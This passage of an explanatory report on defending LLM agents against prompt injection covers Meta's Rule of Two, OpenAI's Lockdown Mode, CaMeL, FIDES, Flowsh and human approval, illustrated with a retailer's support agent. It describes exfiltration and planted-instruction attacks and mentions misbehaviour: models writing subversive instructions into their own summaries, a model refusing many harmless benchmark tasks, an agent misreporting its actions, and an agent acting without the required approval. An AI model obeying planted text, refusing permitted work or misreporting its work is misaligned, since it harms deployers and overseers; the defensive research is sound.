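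Strictly speaking, the two results do not conflict. A reader pointed out to Willison that Claude had never followed a malicious instruction in Rehberger's attack, and Willison agreed that the attack was not a classic prompt injection. The harm came from files in the agent's environment. A model could therefore learn to refuse every planted instruction and still run an attacker's program.

Anthropic itself says that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Rehberger advises running unattended agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted network access, and keeping passwords and personal files out of it. For the retailer, the closest equivalent would be to let the agent open only the record of the customer it is answering. An email that got past every filter could then expose that customer's data but not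 the whole database.

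## Which capabilities should a deployer keep apart?

No test can show that an agent will refuse every planted instruction, so a deployer has to plan for the day its agent follows one. The harm then depends on what the agent is able to do. On 31 October 2025 Meta published a rule for limiting this. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of these three properties within a session:

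- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Some tasks need all three capabilities. If the agent cannot split such a task by starting a new session, Meta advises against letting it work autonomously. At a minimum, the agent needs supervision, either by a person who approves its actions or by "another reliable means of validation".

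It makes sense to apply the limit to each session because a planted instruction stays in the model's working text until the session ends and can influence every later step. A new session starts without that text. The retailer could let its agent read strangers' emails in one session and reorder stock in another, as long as no text passes between the two.

Meta borrowed the name from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* warns against code that combines untrustworthy inputs, high privilege and an unsafe programming language, in which ordinary mistakes let an attacker corrupt the computer's memory. A browser developer can often solve the problem by choosing a safer language, but an agent's developer can't switch to a language model that reliably separates instructions from data, so they have to give up some of the agent's inputs, data or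 actions.

### From sending data to changing anything

The lethal trifecta describes data theft, so it covers only ways of sending data out. The Rule of Two also covers actions that change "state", which is whatever a system has stored, such as a bank balance, a file or the status of an order.

Suppose the retailer's agent reads customers' emails, opens their records and issues refunds, but cannot send messages. It has only two parts of the trifecta but all three of Meta's properties, so Meta's rule requires a person to approve the refunds. Willison welcomed this broader coverage because prompt injection can cause harms he considers nastier than data theft. Meta also widened "private data" to include sensitive systems, such as the settings of a live website.

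The rule's wording leaves open whether "change state" covers the agent's own memory. The question comes from mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security researcher's notes on the rule. Many agents keep notes between sessions. If the support agent copies part of a hostile email into its notes, the model will read that text again in a later session, perhaps one with different permissions. A deployer should therefore count saving to lasting memory as a change of state, and treat whatever the agent later reads from that memory as untrusted.

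### Meta's example configurations

Meta's travel assistant searches the web and uses a customer's private information to make bookings. Because it handles both untrusted input and private data, Meta restricts its actions. The customer confirms every reservation or deposit, and the assistant opens only web addresses that trusted sources returned, never ones it has constructed. As mbgsec notes, Meta narrows the outbound channel instead of removing it. This preserves more of the product's functions, but the protection depends on how narrow the channel is. Anthropic had a similar rule for Claude's web-fetch tool, and Ayush Paul still got data out through links that the rule allowed.

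The research browser reads web pages, fills in forms and sends requests to any address, so it has to work without private data. Meta runs it in a sandbox without the user's saved logins and limits the information it has about the user beyond the original request. OpenAI's Atlas browser has a comparable "logged out mode", which Willison calls a tried and tested pattern. An agent run this way cannot do anything that requires the user's account.

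Meta's internal coder writes and runs code across a company's own systems, some of them live. It needs sensitive access and the power to change things, so Meta restricts its inputs by filtering everything the model reads according to who wrote it. People review material the filter has wrongly excluded. mbgsec doubts this would work well, since most code changes carry no digital signature proving who made them. A filter on what the model reads might also have missed the malicious file in Rehberger's attack on Claude Code.

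An agent can also change configuration during a session. In Meta's example, it starts with internet access and no access to internal systems, then loses the ability to communicate externally before it gains access to those systems. The switch has to be one-way because the web pages remain in the working text. If the agent regained internet access after reading internal files, an instruction on one of those pages could make it send the files out. The agent must also lose the power to alter the internal systems, or it would still have all three properties. The retailer's agent could look up a product manual online, then lose web access before opening the customer's record to draft a reply.

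### Three versions of the support agent

| Property removed | How the agent works | What the retailer gives up | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Customers pick an order and a type of request from a form, and the agent reads nothing they have written | Help with any problem that the form does not anticipate | Mistakes with records; instructions from a malicious employee; fraud by customers who pick a false reason |
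| Private data and sensitive systems | The agent answers each email in a new session, using only published policies and product information | Answers about a particular order, which is what most customers want | Abuse or false promises under the retailer's name |
| Changing state and communicating externally | The agent reads the email and the customer's record, then drafts a reply for staff to send | Instant replies, and much of the saving in staff time | A misleading draft that staff send anyway; images in the draft that leak data when staff open it |

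The form follows the rule most closely, but it gives up the agent's main advantage over an ordinary website, its ability to understand what people write. Drafting takes a lot of staff time at scale. If the retailer receives 10,000 emails a day and staff spend 30 seconds checking each draft, the checks take about 83 hours a day, the full-time work of about ten people.

Removing private data is also harder than it looks in the table. mbgsec asks how anyone could separate spam, which is untrusted, from private emails when both arrive in the same inbox. Meta proposes letting a personal email assistant read only messages from trusted senders, such as close friends. The retailer can't rely on a list of trusted senders because its customers are strangers. Using a separate session for each customer at least stops one customer's email from exposing another's.

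A less restrictive design limits the agent's access to private data and its external communication without removing either. An ordinary program looks up the customer by the sender's address and gives the agent only that customer's record. The agent writes a plain-text reply, and the program sends it to the address on file. The agent cannot choose a recipient, copy anyone in, or add links and images. If the agent follows a planted instruction, any private data it reveals goes to the customer it belongs to. Someone who forges a customer's address does not receive the reply, because the program sends it to the real customer.

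This design treats the customer as a trusted recipient only for their own record. Meta accepts trusted recipients as a way to restrict the outbound channel, though the retailer would be stretching the idea. It fails if an attacker has taken over the customer's mailbox. The record must not include staff notes that the customer should not see. Staff would have to handle emails from unknown addresses, and refunds would still need approval.

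### Why the outbound channel is usually cheapest to restrict

Willison favours cutting the outbound channel because this reduces the system's usefulness the least. Deployers usually want an agent because it can work with private data and outside content, but they can often limit its outgoing messages and requests to a few destinations without losing anything they need.

Outbound limits are also easier to enforce. Checking an address against a list gives the same answer every time, but no program can reliably decide whether a sentence in an email is an attack. The limit can also be enforced completely outside the agent. NVIDIA describes deploying agents on company infrastructure with a network firewall that controls outgoing connections, so nothing the model writes can change the rules.

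This advantage disappears if the deployer overlooks a channel. The channel was a search box in Notion's case and an image in an answer in Microsoft's. The advantage is also smaller for an agent whose job is to write to strangers. The retailer needs outgoing email, but it can set the recipient and the format in advance.

### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI applied this approach to ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting it announced in February 2026 for business, education and healthcare plans (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*). Personal accounts began to get it in June.

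The setting turns off Agent Mode and Deep Research, the feature that compiles reports from the web. ChatGPT can no longer download files for analysis, and code written in its Canvas editor cannot use the network. ChatGPT can still browse the web, but it sees only saved copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also no longer fetches images from the web, which blocks the kind of route EchoLeak used in Microsoft's product.

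Planted instructions can still reach the model when OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* is on. According to the company's help page for the setting, instructions in an uploaded file or a saved web page could make an answer wrong. The setting does not affect memory, file uploads, conversation sharing or network access in Codex. Someone with a personal account can also turn it off for a single chat.

In company-managed workspaces, administrators choose which connected apps stay on in Lockdown Mode. OpenAI advises them to consider who could see the result of each action. It recommends against allowing any action in an untrusted app, and against letting ChatGPT write to a trusted app unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker would not see the result. For the retailer, a note that only staff can read would pass this test, but a comment on an order page that customers can open would be an outgoing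 message. Reading from a trusted app carries less risk of a leak by itself, though it gives an attacker more to steal. An administrator who turns on Lockdown Mode and then connects a customer database and an unrestricted email tool restores the dangerous combination.

In February, OpenAI described the intended users as "a small set of highly security-conscious users", such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and wrote that most people did not need the setting. By late 2026, the help page had broadened the description to people and organisations that handle sensitive data and want stricter protection. That could easily include a retailer with a large customer database.

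Willison argues that the existence of Lockdown Mode implies that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI's announcement largely supports him. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address some risks of network access, and it labels the features concerned "Elevated Risk".

OpenAI may still be right that most users are better off with the protection off by default. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan meals would lose useful features and gain little by turning it on. But that judgement depends on what an attacker could steal, and a deployer knows far more than OpenAI about the data it has connected. OpenAI chose the default for a much wider public, so a company that leaves the protection off needs a reason based on its own data.

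Lockdown Mode can also fail. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported in November 2026 that the security company Check Point had found a way around it, which OpenAI then closed. OpenAI does not guarantee that the setting prevents every leak.

### What the Rule of Two misses

Willison objected to a Meta diagram that labelled every pair of properties "safe", arguing that an agent can do harm without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the rule covers access to any sensitive system, not only to private data. An agent without such access can write and communicate freely, but only with systems that do not matter to its user's security, as in a sandbox. Willison reports that Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

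Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection but makes the rule harder to apply, because the retailer would have to decide whether its outgoing mail is a sensitive system. If it is, an agent that answers strangers' emails without access to the customer database still has all three properties and needs supervision. If it isn't, the agent satisfies the rule even though it could promise a customer a refund that the retailer does not owe. Outgoing mail probably should count as sensitive, since customers will hold the retailer to what it writes.

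The Rule of Two can also fail when several agents work together. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, built a team of five agents to pay a small firm's suppliers. One read suppliers' emails, while others consulted private records, approved payments or made them. Each agent satisfied the rule, but they passed text to one another, so an instruction in an email could reach an agent that saw private data and could carry out the instruction.

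Alhindi therefore checks the whole team. The team breaks the rule if untrusted text and private data can both reach the same agent, directly or through other agents, and that agent can change state or send something out. Four of the five agents failed this check.

Alhindi then sent the team an email that appeared to come from a supplier and asked for a change of bank details. The planted request reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and in 7 the coordinator changed the supplier's account. No money went to the attacker, because each invoice had already been approved with the old account, but the next payment would have gone to the new one. Alhindi replaced the email-reading agent with an ordinary program that extracts four fields from each invoice. After that, no part of the request reached any agent in 40 runs. The test used one email and one fairly old model, GPT-4o mini, so the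 rates may not apply elsewhere. But the path from the email to the coordinator exists whatever the model, and a retailer could create a similar one by dividing its support agent into a reader, a researcher and a writer.

Some security professionals worry that a slogan this simple breeds false confidence, and a version from industry shows how that can happen. CX Today's *The Design Principle That Could Make or Break Enterprise AI Adoption* reports that Adel El Hallak, a vice-president at NVIDIA, applies the term "lethal trifecta" to unrestricted internet access, an internal knowledge base and a coding terminal. It quotes him as saying, "Two of those three, no problem." But internet access provides both untrusted input and a way to send data out, so an agent with internet access and the knowledge base has all three capabilities on Willison's list, even though it has only two of the items on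 El Hallak's.

Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, not a substitute for it, and warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without reading it. The rule does not address an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or spam, or the less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an answer. Meta also expects the rule to suit some popular uses poorly, such as background tasks where nobody is available to approve actions.

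In November 2025, Willison still judged it the best practical advice available, given how poorly defences based on detection had performed. It works well as a minimum. It clearly warns deployers against running an unsupervised agent with all three properties, but they still have to consider what an agent with only two can do.

### A configuration checklist

| Setting | What to configure | On the support agent |
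|---|---|---|
| Data scope | Give access only to the records and fields that the task needs, and make them read-only where possible | The record of the customer who wrote, without staff notes |
| Input sources | List everything the agent reads and identify what outsiders can write, including text in the company's own records | Emails, attachments and delivery notes are untrusted; no web browsing |
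| Outbound channels | Enforce a list of destinations and accounts outside the model; block images and links that load outside content | Plain-text replies to the address on file |
| Credentials | Keep passwords and access keys in the tools' own programs, where the model cannot read them, and limit what each key can do | A lookup tool that returns one customer's record, with no key to the whole database |
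| Memory between sessions | Turn it off unless the task needs it, and treat saved text as untrusted | A new session for every email |

Restricting the data an agent can access limits the loss if other safeguards fail. Check Point demonstrated another ChatGPT flaw in 2026 by extracting messages from a connected Gmail account. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* explains that how much an attacker could take depended on what the victim's session could already access.

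Permissions should also match the task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that can search and write notes but has no access to messaging, credentials or software deployment tools. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that the deployer should withdraw or narrow permissions once the task is complete. Otherwise an agent that needed the refund tool for one case in March may still have it in June.

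Credentials deserve separate attention because one key often gives access to far more than the task requires. Alhindi describes an attack in which an agent reading public comments on GitHub, a code-sharing site, copied material from private projects into public view. The agent's access key covered every project. For coding agents that must see a key, Willison recommends using one for a test account with a strict spending limit, so that anyone who steals it gains little.

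An agent's memory can be unsafe even when no outsider has tampered with it. When an agent's working text grows too long, many systems have the model summarise it and continue from the summary. Willison (2026) describes a report in which OpenAI caught some models, during training, adding instructions to these summaries that subverted their own later behaviour. A deployer should not assume that text is trustworthy just because the agent wrote it.

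Alhindi also measured how much least privilege helps, using the banking and workplace-chat tasks in AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 48 percent of the time when the agent had every tool available, and 7 percent when it had only the tools its task required. Without an attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 68 to 58 percent under the restriction. This drop was not statistically significant, but an experiment with only 37 tasks could easily fail to detect a real one.

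These figures probably overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Alhindi knew from AgentDojo's model solutions exactly which tools each task needed. A retailer has to set permissions before it knows what a customer will ask, so it will probably grant more tools than the request needs. Every attack that still succeeded used only tools that the task required. In about half of these attacks, the agent had a payment tool to pay a bill and used it to pay the attacker. A deployer that gives an agent such a tool therefore also has to limit whom the agent can pay and how much.

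## How can an agent read untrusted content and still act safely?

A cap on refunds limits what a planted instruction can cost the retailer, but the agent can still pay a fraudulent refund. A deployer can go further by controlling how much outsiders' text influences what the agent does.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets out the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that harms the system or its surroundings. The agent's output must also be safe to pass on, so it must not include text that would mislead another agent or a link that leaks data. Meta's Rule of Two keeps an unsupervised agent from combining three risky properties, whereas the paper's principle allows all three, provided that outsiders' text cannot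 steer the agent's actions.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on today's language models can offer reliable guarantees, so each of their six design patterns limits an agent to certain kinds of task.

### Six design patterns

An action selector uses the model only to match a request to an entry on a fixed list of actions. The model reads a customer's message and picks an action, such as "send a link to the latest order", and an ordinary program carries it out. The model never reads the result, so instructions planted in an order record or a web page cannot reach it. A hostile request can at worst trigger an action already on the list. But the agent cannot help with requests the list doesn't cover, or reason about the results of an action.

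In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model takes the user's request and writes a list of tool calls before it reads anything else. For example, if the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss's address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry cannot add a step or change the recipient, though it can still change the contents of the email. The pattern also gives no protection if the request contains planted text, as it might when a user pastes text from a website.

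The map-reduce pattern suits tasks that involve many documents. A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns an answer in a narrow format, such as yes or no. A program or another model then combines the answers. If the task is to collect this month's invoices, for example, each copy reports whether its file is an invoice. A malicious file can end up wrongly included, but it cannot affect how the agent treats the other files. The protection depends on the answers being too narrow to contain an instruction, so the pattern does not suit tasks that need free-text summaries.

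The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, divides the work between a privileged model that can use tools and a quarantined model that cannot. Only the quarantined model reads untrusted content. When it finds an address in an email, for example, an ordinary program stores the address under a variable name. The privileged model can put that name into a tool call without seeing the address, and the program fills in the address when the call runs. Planted text never reaches the model that has the tools, but an attacker can still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address.

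In code then execute, the privileged model turns the request into a complete program, with conditions and loops, that calls tools and quarantined models. A program can handle more complicated tasks than a list of steps can, and a checker can trace where each value in it came from. As with a simple plan, planted text can change the contents of a message but cannot add steps to the program.

Context minimisation protects against malicious instructions from the person making the request. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a large discount. The model turns the question into a database query, the system deletes the customer's message from the model's context, and the model writes its answer from the query's results. The instruction can no longer influence the answer directly, though it could have influenced the query. The answer also cannot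 address details that the query left out.

### An email assistant under three designs

One of the ten case studies from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues is an assistant that searches a user's email and calendar, summarises what it finds and sends messages for the user. The user might ask about the status of a project, have the assistant tell regular collaborators about a holiday, or have it answer an email with the information the sender requested. Users have no reason to attack their own assistant, but outsiders might use emails and calendar invitations to try to make it leak internal plans, send a colleague a request in the user's name, or delete a message the user needs to see.

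The assistant could ask the user to confirm each consequential action. A careful user at a desktop computer would probably notice a wrong recipient but could miss data encoded in invisible characters. Checking the action by voice on a smartwatch would be harder still. Messages to colleagues would need confirmation too, because an attacker may want the assistant to ask a colleague to approve something.

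Fixing the plan in advance should make this assistant only slightly less useful, since the choice and order of its actions seldom need to depend on the contents of an email. The plan does need some flexibility. To send the holiday message, for example, the assistant must first work out who the regular collaborators are. But when the user replies to an attacker's email, an instruction in that email could still make the assistant look up extra sensitive information and hide it in the reply, because the plan already includes both searching and replying.

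The dual-model design keeps the attacker's text away from the model that has the tools. But the quarantined model still needs private data to draft the reply, and it can hide some of that data in the draft, which the privileged model sends without reading. The fixed plan allows the same leak, because both designs control which actions the agent takes but not what information goes into them. The retailer's support agent would be very vulnerable to this because it does little except answer emails with information the sender wants.

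### How CaMeL handles one email

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* in 2025, also controls the information. It combines code then execute with a label on every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads only the trusted request and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python.
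2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter asks a quarantined model without tools and stores the answer.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a short piece of code called a policy checks the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

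On the support agent, the trusted request has to come from the retailer, because the customer's email is untrusted. Suppose the retailer gives a standing instruction to answer questions about deliveries. A simplified plan might look like this, with "ask_reader" standing for a question to the quarantined model:

```
email  = read_email(newest)
number = ask_reader("Find the order number", email)
order  = find_order(number)
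reply  = ask_reader("State when this order will arrive", email, order)
send_email(to=email.sender, body=reply)
```

If a customer called Ana asks about her own order, the interpreter attaches these labels:

| Value | Sources | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| email | Ana | Ana and the retailer |
| number | Ana's email | Ana and the retailer |
| order | The customer database, including notes Ana typed | Ana and the retailer |
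| reply | The email and the order | Ana and the retailer |

A value made from several others keeps all their restrictions, so only people allowed to read every source may read the result. The retailer's policy for the email tool allows a message only if the recipient may read its body. Ana may read this one, so the interpreter sends the reply.

Suppose an outsider writes from another address and quotes Ana's order number. The plan runs as before and finds Ana's order. The outsider and the retailer may read the email, while Ana and the retailer may read the order. Only the retailer may read both, so the interpreter blocks the reply to the outsider.

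If the email also contains an instruction to send out the whole customer list, only the quarantined model reads it, not the privileged one. The quarantined model has no tool for looking up other customers and cannot add steps to the plan. These protections work even if nobody recognises the email as an attack.

### What CaMeL costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a survey, summarises CaMeL's results as stopping nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, the public benchmark of simulated workplaces, with comparable task performance. However, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that CaMeL and a similar Microsoft system reduced task completion by up to 30 percent on the same benchmark.

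Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured the trade-off with newer models. They divided AgentDojo's tools among small teams of agents and ran CaMeL on each agent. They left out CaMeL's data policies, so the results show only the effect of keeping untrusted text away from the planner.

| Model | Harmless tasks completed, without and with CaMeL | Successful attacks, without and with CaMeL |
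|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% → 73.2% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% → 84.4% | 1.5% → 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% → 38.1% | 36.1% → 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% → 42.3% | 24.6% → 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% → 13.4% | 2.1% → 0.0% |

Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark resembles an attack, so its task figures exclude them. The older models lost around half of the tasks they could otherwise complete. GPT-5.5 lost about 13 tasks in every 100 with no measurable benefit, because all 949 attacks already failed against it.

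But these attacks were fixed, so they provide little evidence about an attacker who adapts. A deployer that accepts the loss with GPT-5.5 gets protection that does not depend on the model's judgement. The size of the loss also depends on the task. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's score by about 5 percentage points and Fable 5's by about 21.

Most of the failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a plan before it saw any data. An ordinary agent can call another tool if it discovers halfway through that it needs one, but an agent using CaMeL can take only the steps that the planner anticipated. Sometimes an agent returned data for a slightly different machine or period from the one requested, and the plan continued without adjusting for the difference.

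### Labels without a fixed plan

CaMeL is a form of information-flow control, a method from the 1970s that labels data and limits where it can go. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. Anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies such labels to agents that plan one step at a time. The system, FIDES, built at Microsoft, hides untrusted results behind names, as in the dual-model pattern. The planning model can either send a quarantined model a narrow question about a hidden result or read the full result itself. If it reads the full result, FIDES marks the model's entire working text as untrusted and blocks any later action that requires trusted input. An agent could therefore read a web page and answer a question about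 it, but could not then make a payment.

FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With the policy checks off, every design that Costa and colleagues tested was still open to practical attacks, so hiding the untrusted text was not enough. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8 percent more tasks than a basic agent with the same kind of checks when both used GPT-4o, and 16 percent more when both used OpenAI's o1.

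Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparisons exaggerate how much these systems limit an agent. Researchers tend to compare a protected agent working alone with an unprotected agent that can take any action without approval, although a careful deployer would have a person approve the unprotected agent's consequential actions. A fairer measure is how many tasks each agent can finish safely without asking anyone. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3 percent of AgentDojo's tasks without asking, and FIDES finished 50.1 percent.

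Their own system, Prudentia, reached 59.1 percent. It gives the planning model the labels and policies to plan around. It can also prompt the user to vouch for a piece of text. If a trustworthy email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions, though a mistaken approval would let an attacker direct all ten.

Prudentia also stopped every attack in WASP, a test of agents that use websites. Attacks on the unprotected agent succeeded between 15 and 61 percent of the time, depending on the model and the site. Prudentia needed no approvals in this test, but the tasks were unusually easy to protect because the agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither action depends on the contents of the page.

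Stricter rules can reduce task completion much more. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) presents an agent that checks the labels in a complete plan before it runs any tool. Attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero, but task completion fell from 53 to 29 percent, mainly because the checks rejected plans that used a tool's untrusted output in an action requiring trusted data. Many legitimate tasks require such plans. To pay a supplier's invoice, for instance, an agent may have to take the account number from a document the supplier wrote, and an attacker could supply a false number in the same way.

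SPA also keeps its labels on anything the agent saves for later requests. The planner sees only a description of each saved item, so it can reuse Monday's invoice on Tuesday without reading any instructions hidden in it. In a version of AgentDojo with several linked requests, attacks succeeded 0.2 percent of the time, but task completion fell from 62.5 to 35.3 percent.

### Commands and commercial products

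Coding agents are harder to protect with labels because they run shell commands, typed instructions that can start any program on a computer. A checker cannot reliably predict what such a command will do. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) therefore monitors each command as it runs. It records which files and websites the command reads and holds its changes to files in a temporary layer. When the command finishes, Flowsh applies the changes if the policy allows all of them. Otherwise, the user has to approve or reject the whole set. Flowsh checks network requests before they leave, since nobody can recall data that has reached another server.

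Kim and colleagues' security test for Flowsh was unusually demanding because it gave the attacker full control of the model's output once a prompt injection had occurred. Better wording could not have helped the attacker under those conditions. None of the attacks in the 19 cases succeeded, although 19 cases cannot cover every way to get data out of a computer.

Flowsh also needed fewer approvals than a permissive sandbox that requested approval for every action it could not guarantee to be safe. In office work, it needed about a sixth as many approvals per completed task, but task completion was 7.9 percentage points lower. On a standard set of programming tasks, it needed less than a twentieth as many approvals, and completion was 9.7 points lower. Because Flowsh labels downloaded files as well as text, it might also limit attacks like Rehberger's on Claude Code, in which the agent ran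 a malicious file without following any planted instruction.

Some of this work has reached products. In *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026), Microsoft announced that Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, now included FIDES as an experimental feature. According to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, GitHub's command-line coding assistant also has experimental support, but only for selected tools in GitHub's own connector. The assistant can refuse to post in public once it has read both an outsider's comment and private code. That would stop the kind of GitHub leak Alhindi described and still let the agent work alone on tasks that involve only public or only private projects.

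### Who writes the labels and policies

These checks give the same answer every time, but that answer can be wrong if the labels or policies behind it are wrong. Girrens and Wang point out that CaMeL's guarantees depend on someone writing a correct and complete policy for each tool. If the retailer's policy for the email tool checked the main recipient but not copied addresses, the interpreter would miss an unauthorized copied address every time.

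Labels are also easy to forget, and Microsoft warns that its Agent Framework treats a tool without one as trusted and public. If a support manager connected a tool for reading product reviews and nobody labelled it, the agent would treat strangers' reviews as if the retailer had written them. Microsoft is considering a stricter default, which would be safer but would block more legitimate work until someone added the labels.

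Microsoft published a gateway that adds labels to connectors made without them, but for every tool, a developer has to describe the format of the results, write a function that works out their labels, and write or choose a policy. A retailer without its own programmers would have to rely on its vendor for this.

A simple rule can also mislabel content. GitHub's connector marks content from private projects as private and trusted. If the retailer applied the same rule to its customer database, the delivery note that a customer typed in March would count as trusted in June. The retailer would need separate labels for the fields that customers can fill in.

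Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of agents in which one read a database of job applicants and another sent a summary to a colleague. CaMeL protected each agent, but the coordinating agent put the summary inside its instructions to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole message as trusted and obeyed an instruction planted in the database.

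To prevent this, they gave the agents separate channels for instructions and data, and kept the labels attached to the data. After that, no attack in their tests succeeded. GPT-5.5's task completion fell further, from 73.2 to 66.0 percent, while Fable 5's did not fall any further. They also acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some indirect influences, such as when untrusted data determines whether the plan changes a value. Even a correct policy may therefore sometimes rely on a wrong label.

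### What planted text can still change

A customer's email can make the support agent's reply wrong without breaking any of CaMeL's rules. For example, Ana could word her message so that the quarantined model produces text promising her a refund the retailer does not owe. The interpreter would allow the reply because Ana is permitted to read everything in it and the plan includes sending it. The retailer could prevent this by having the quarantined model return only a delivery date and inserting that date into a fixed sentence, but the reply would then leave any other questions she asked unanswered.

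Planted text can also influence which part of a plan runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner cannot see the screen, so it has to write branches for many possible situations. Its plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 for AgentDojo's tasks. A misleading web page can cause the quarantined model to misreport the screen, and the agent then takes a branch that the planner wrote for a different situation and that suits the attacker.

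Policies help less with agents that click through screens, because the same click can delete a file or close a window, depending on where it lands. The adapted agents also kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models. The retailer therefore has good reason to connect its support agent to the order system through tools with fixed functions, if it can, instead of letting the agent use the same screens as staff.

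### When the plan depends on the email

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response would solve it whatever the data contains. Forwarding today's emails to an archive meets this test if one tool does the forwarding. Completing the tasks on a to-do list does not, because the agent has to read the list to know which tools to use.

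A support inbox fails the test as well. One customer wants to trace a parcel and another wants to return a chair, and the agent needs information from the email to choose the right tool. The retailer can write a branch of the plan for each of a few categories and let the quarantined model sort emails into them. An attacker can then influence which branch runs but cannot create a new one.

Refunds remain difficult because the reason for a refund usually comes from the customer. A policy that required trusted grounds for every payment would block most honest claims along with the fraudulent ones. The retailer could base automatic refunds on its own records, for example when the courier has recorded a parcel as lost, and leave other claims to staff.

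The retailer can also check the branches before using them. The CaMeLoT system of Nikolaou and colleagues maps the paths a plan could take and checks every path against rules before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the system reports the failure to the planner, which tries to repair the plan. One of their example rules requires approval before a security agent disconnects a computer from the network. The retailer could similarly require approval before any refund above a set amount.

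Emails that fit no category would go to staff. If four in five of the retailer's 10,000 daily emails fitted a category, staff would still have to answer the other 2,000.

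## Is human approval an adequate safeguard?

Several of the designs above rely on staff to approve larger refunds, answer emails that fit no category, and send replies that the agent may only draft. Meta also falls back on human approval when an agent needs all three of the properties Meta lists. Approval appeals to deployers because the agent keeps all its capabilities. The retailer's agent can still use the mailbox, the customer database and the email tool, and an employee clicks to approve each email before it is sent.

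Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, found this kind of approval in 15 of 21 systems, more than any other mechanism. It offers strong protection in principle, because no sensitive action runs without someone's consent, but they write that in practice users become "OK-button machines".

### What the reviewer has to see

Human approval helps only if the person giving it can tell a bad action from a good one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, including some of those 80, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect. A one-line command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

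For the support agent, a useful prompt would look something like this:

| | A bare prompt | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Content | "Send reply to customer?" | The whole message and its attachments, with links and invisible characters exposed |
| Destination | The customer's name | The full email address or bank account, and whether it matches the one on file |
| Source of the request | Nothing | The email or database field that prompted the action, and whether an outsider could have written it |
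| Consequence | Nothing | The amount, and whether the retailer can reverse it |

The source of a request matters because a refund to a new account looks the same whether the agent is applying the retailer's policy or obeying a sentence in an email. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67.3 percent of surveyed software practitioners said they were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task. A reviewer at the retailer can apply that test only if they know what the task was and who set it. Labels like those in FIDES could provide this information.

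An ordinary program should fill in the approval prompt from the actual tool call, because planted text can influence anything the model writes about its own actions. The model's account can also be wrong without an attacker. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who used an agent to order a pizza and side dishes. The log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained two.

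The deployer also has to check that the approval prompt appears at all, because the name of a setting is poor evidence of what it does. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With the relevant permission set to "Needs approval", Claude still created an email draft without asking. ChatGPT's agent mode opened Gmail through a remote browser for which they could find no permission settings. Both products may have changed since.

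### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

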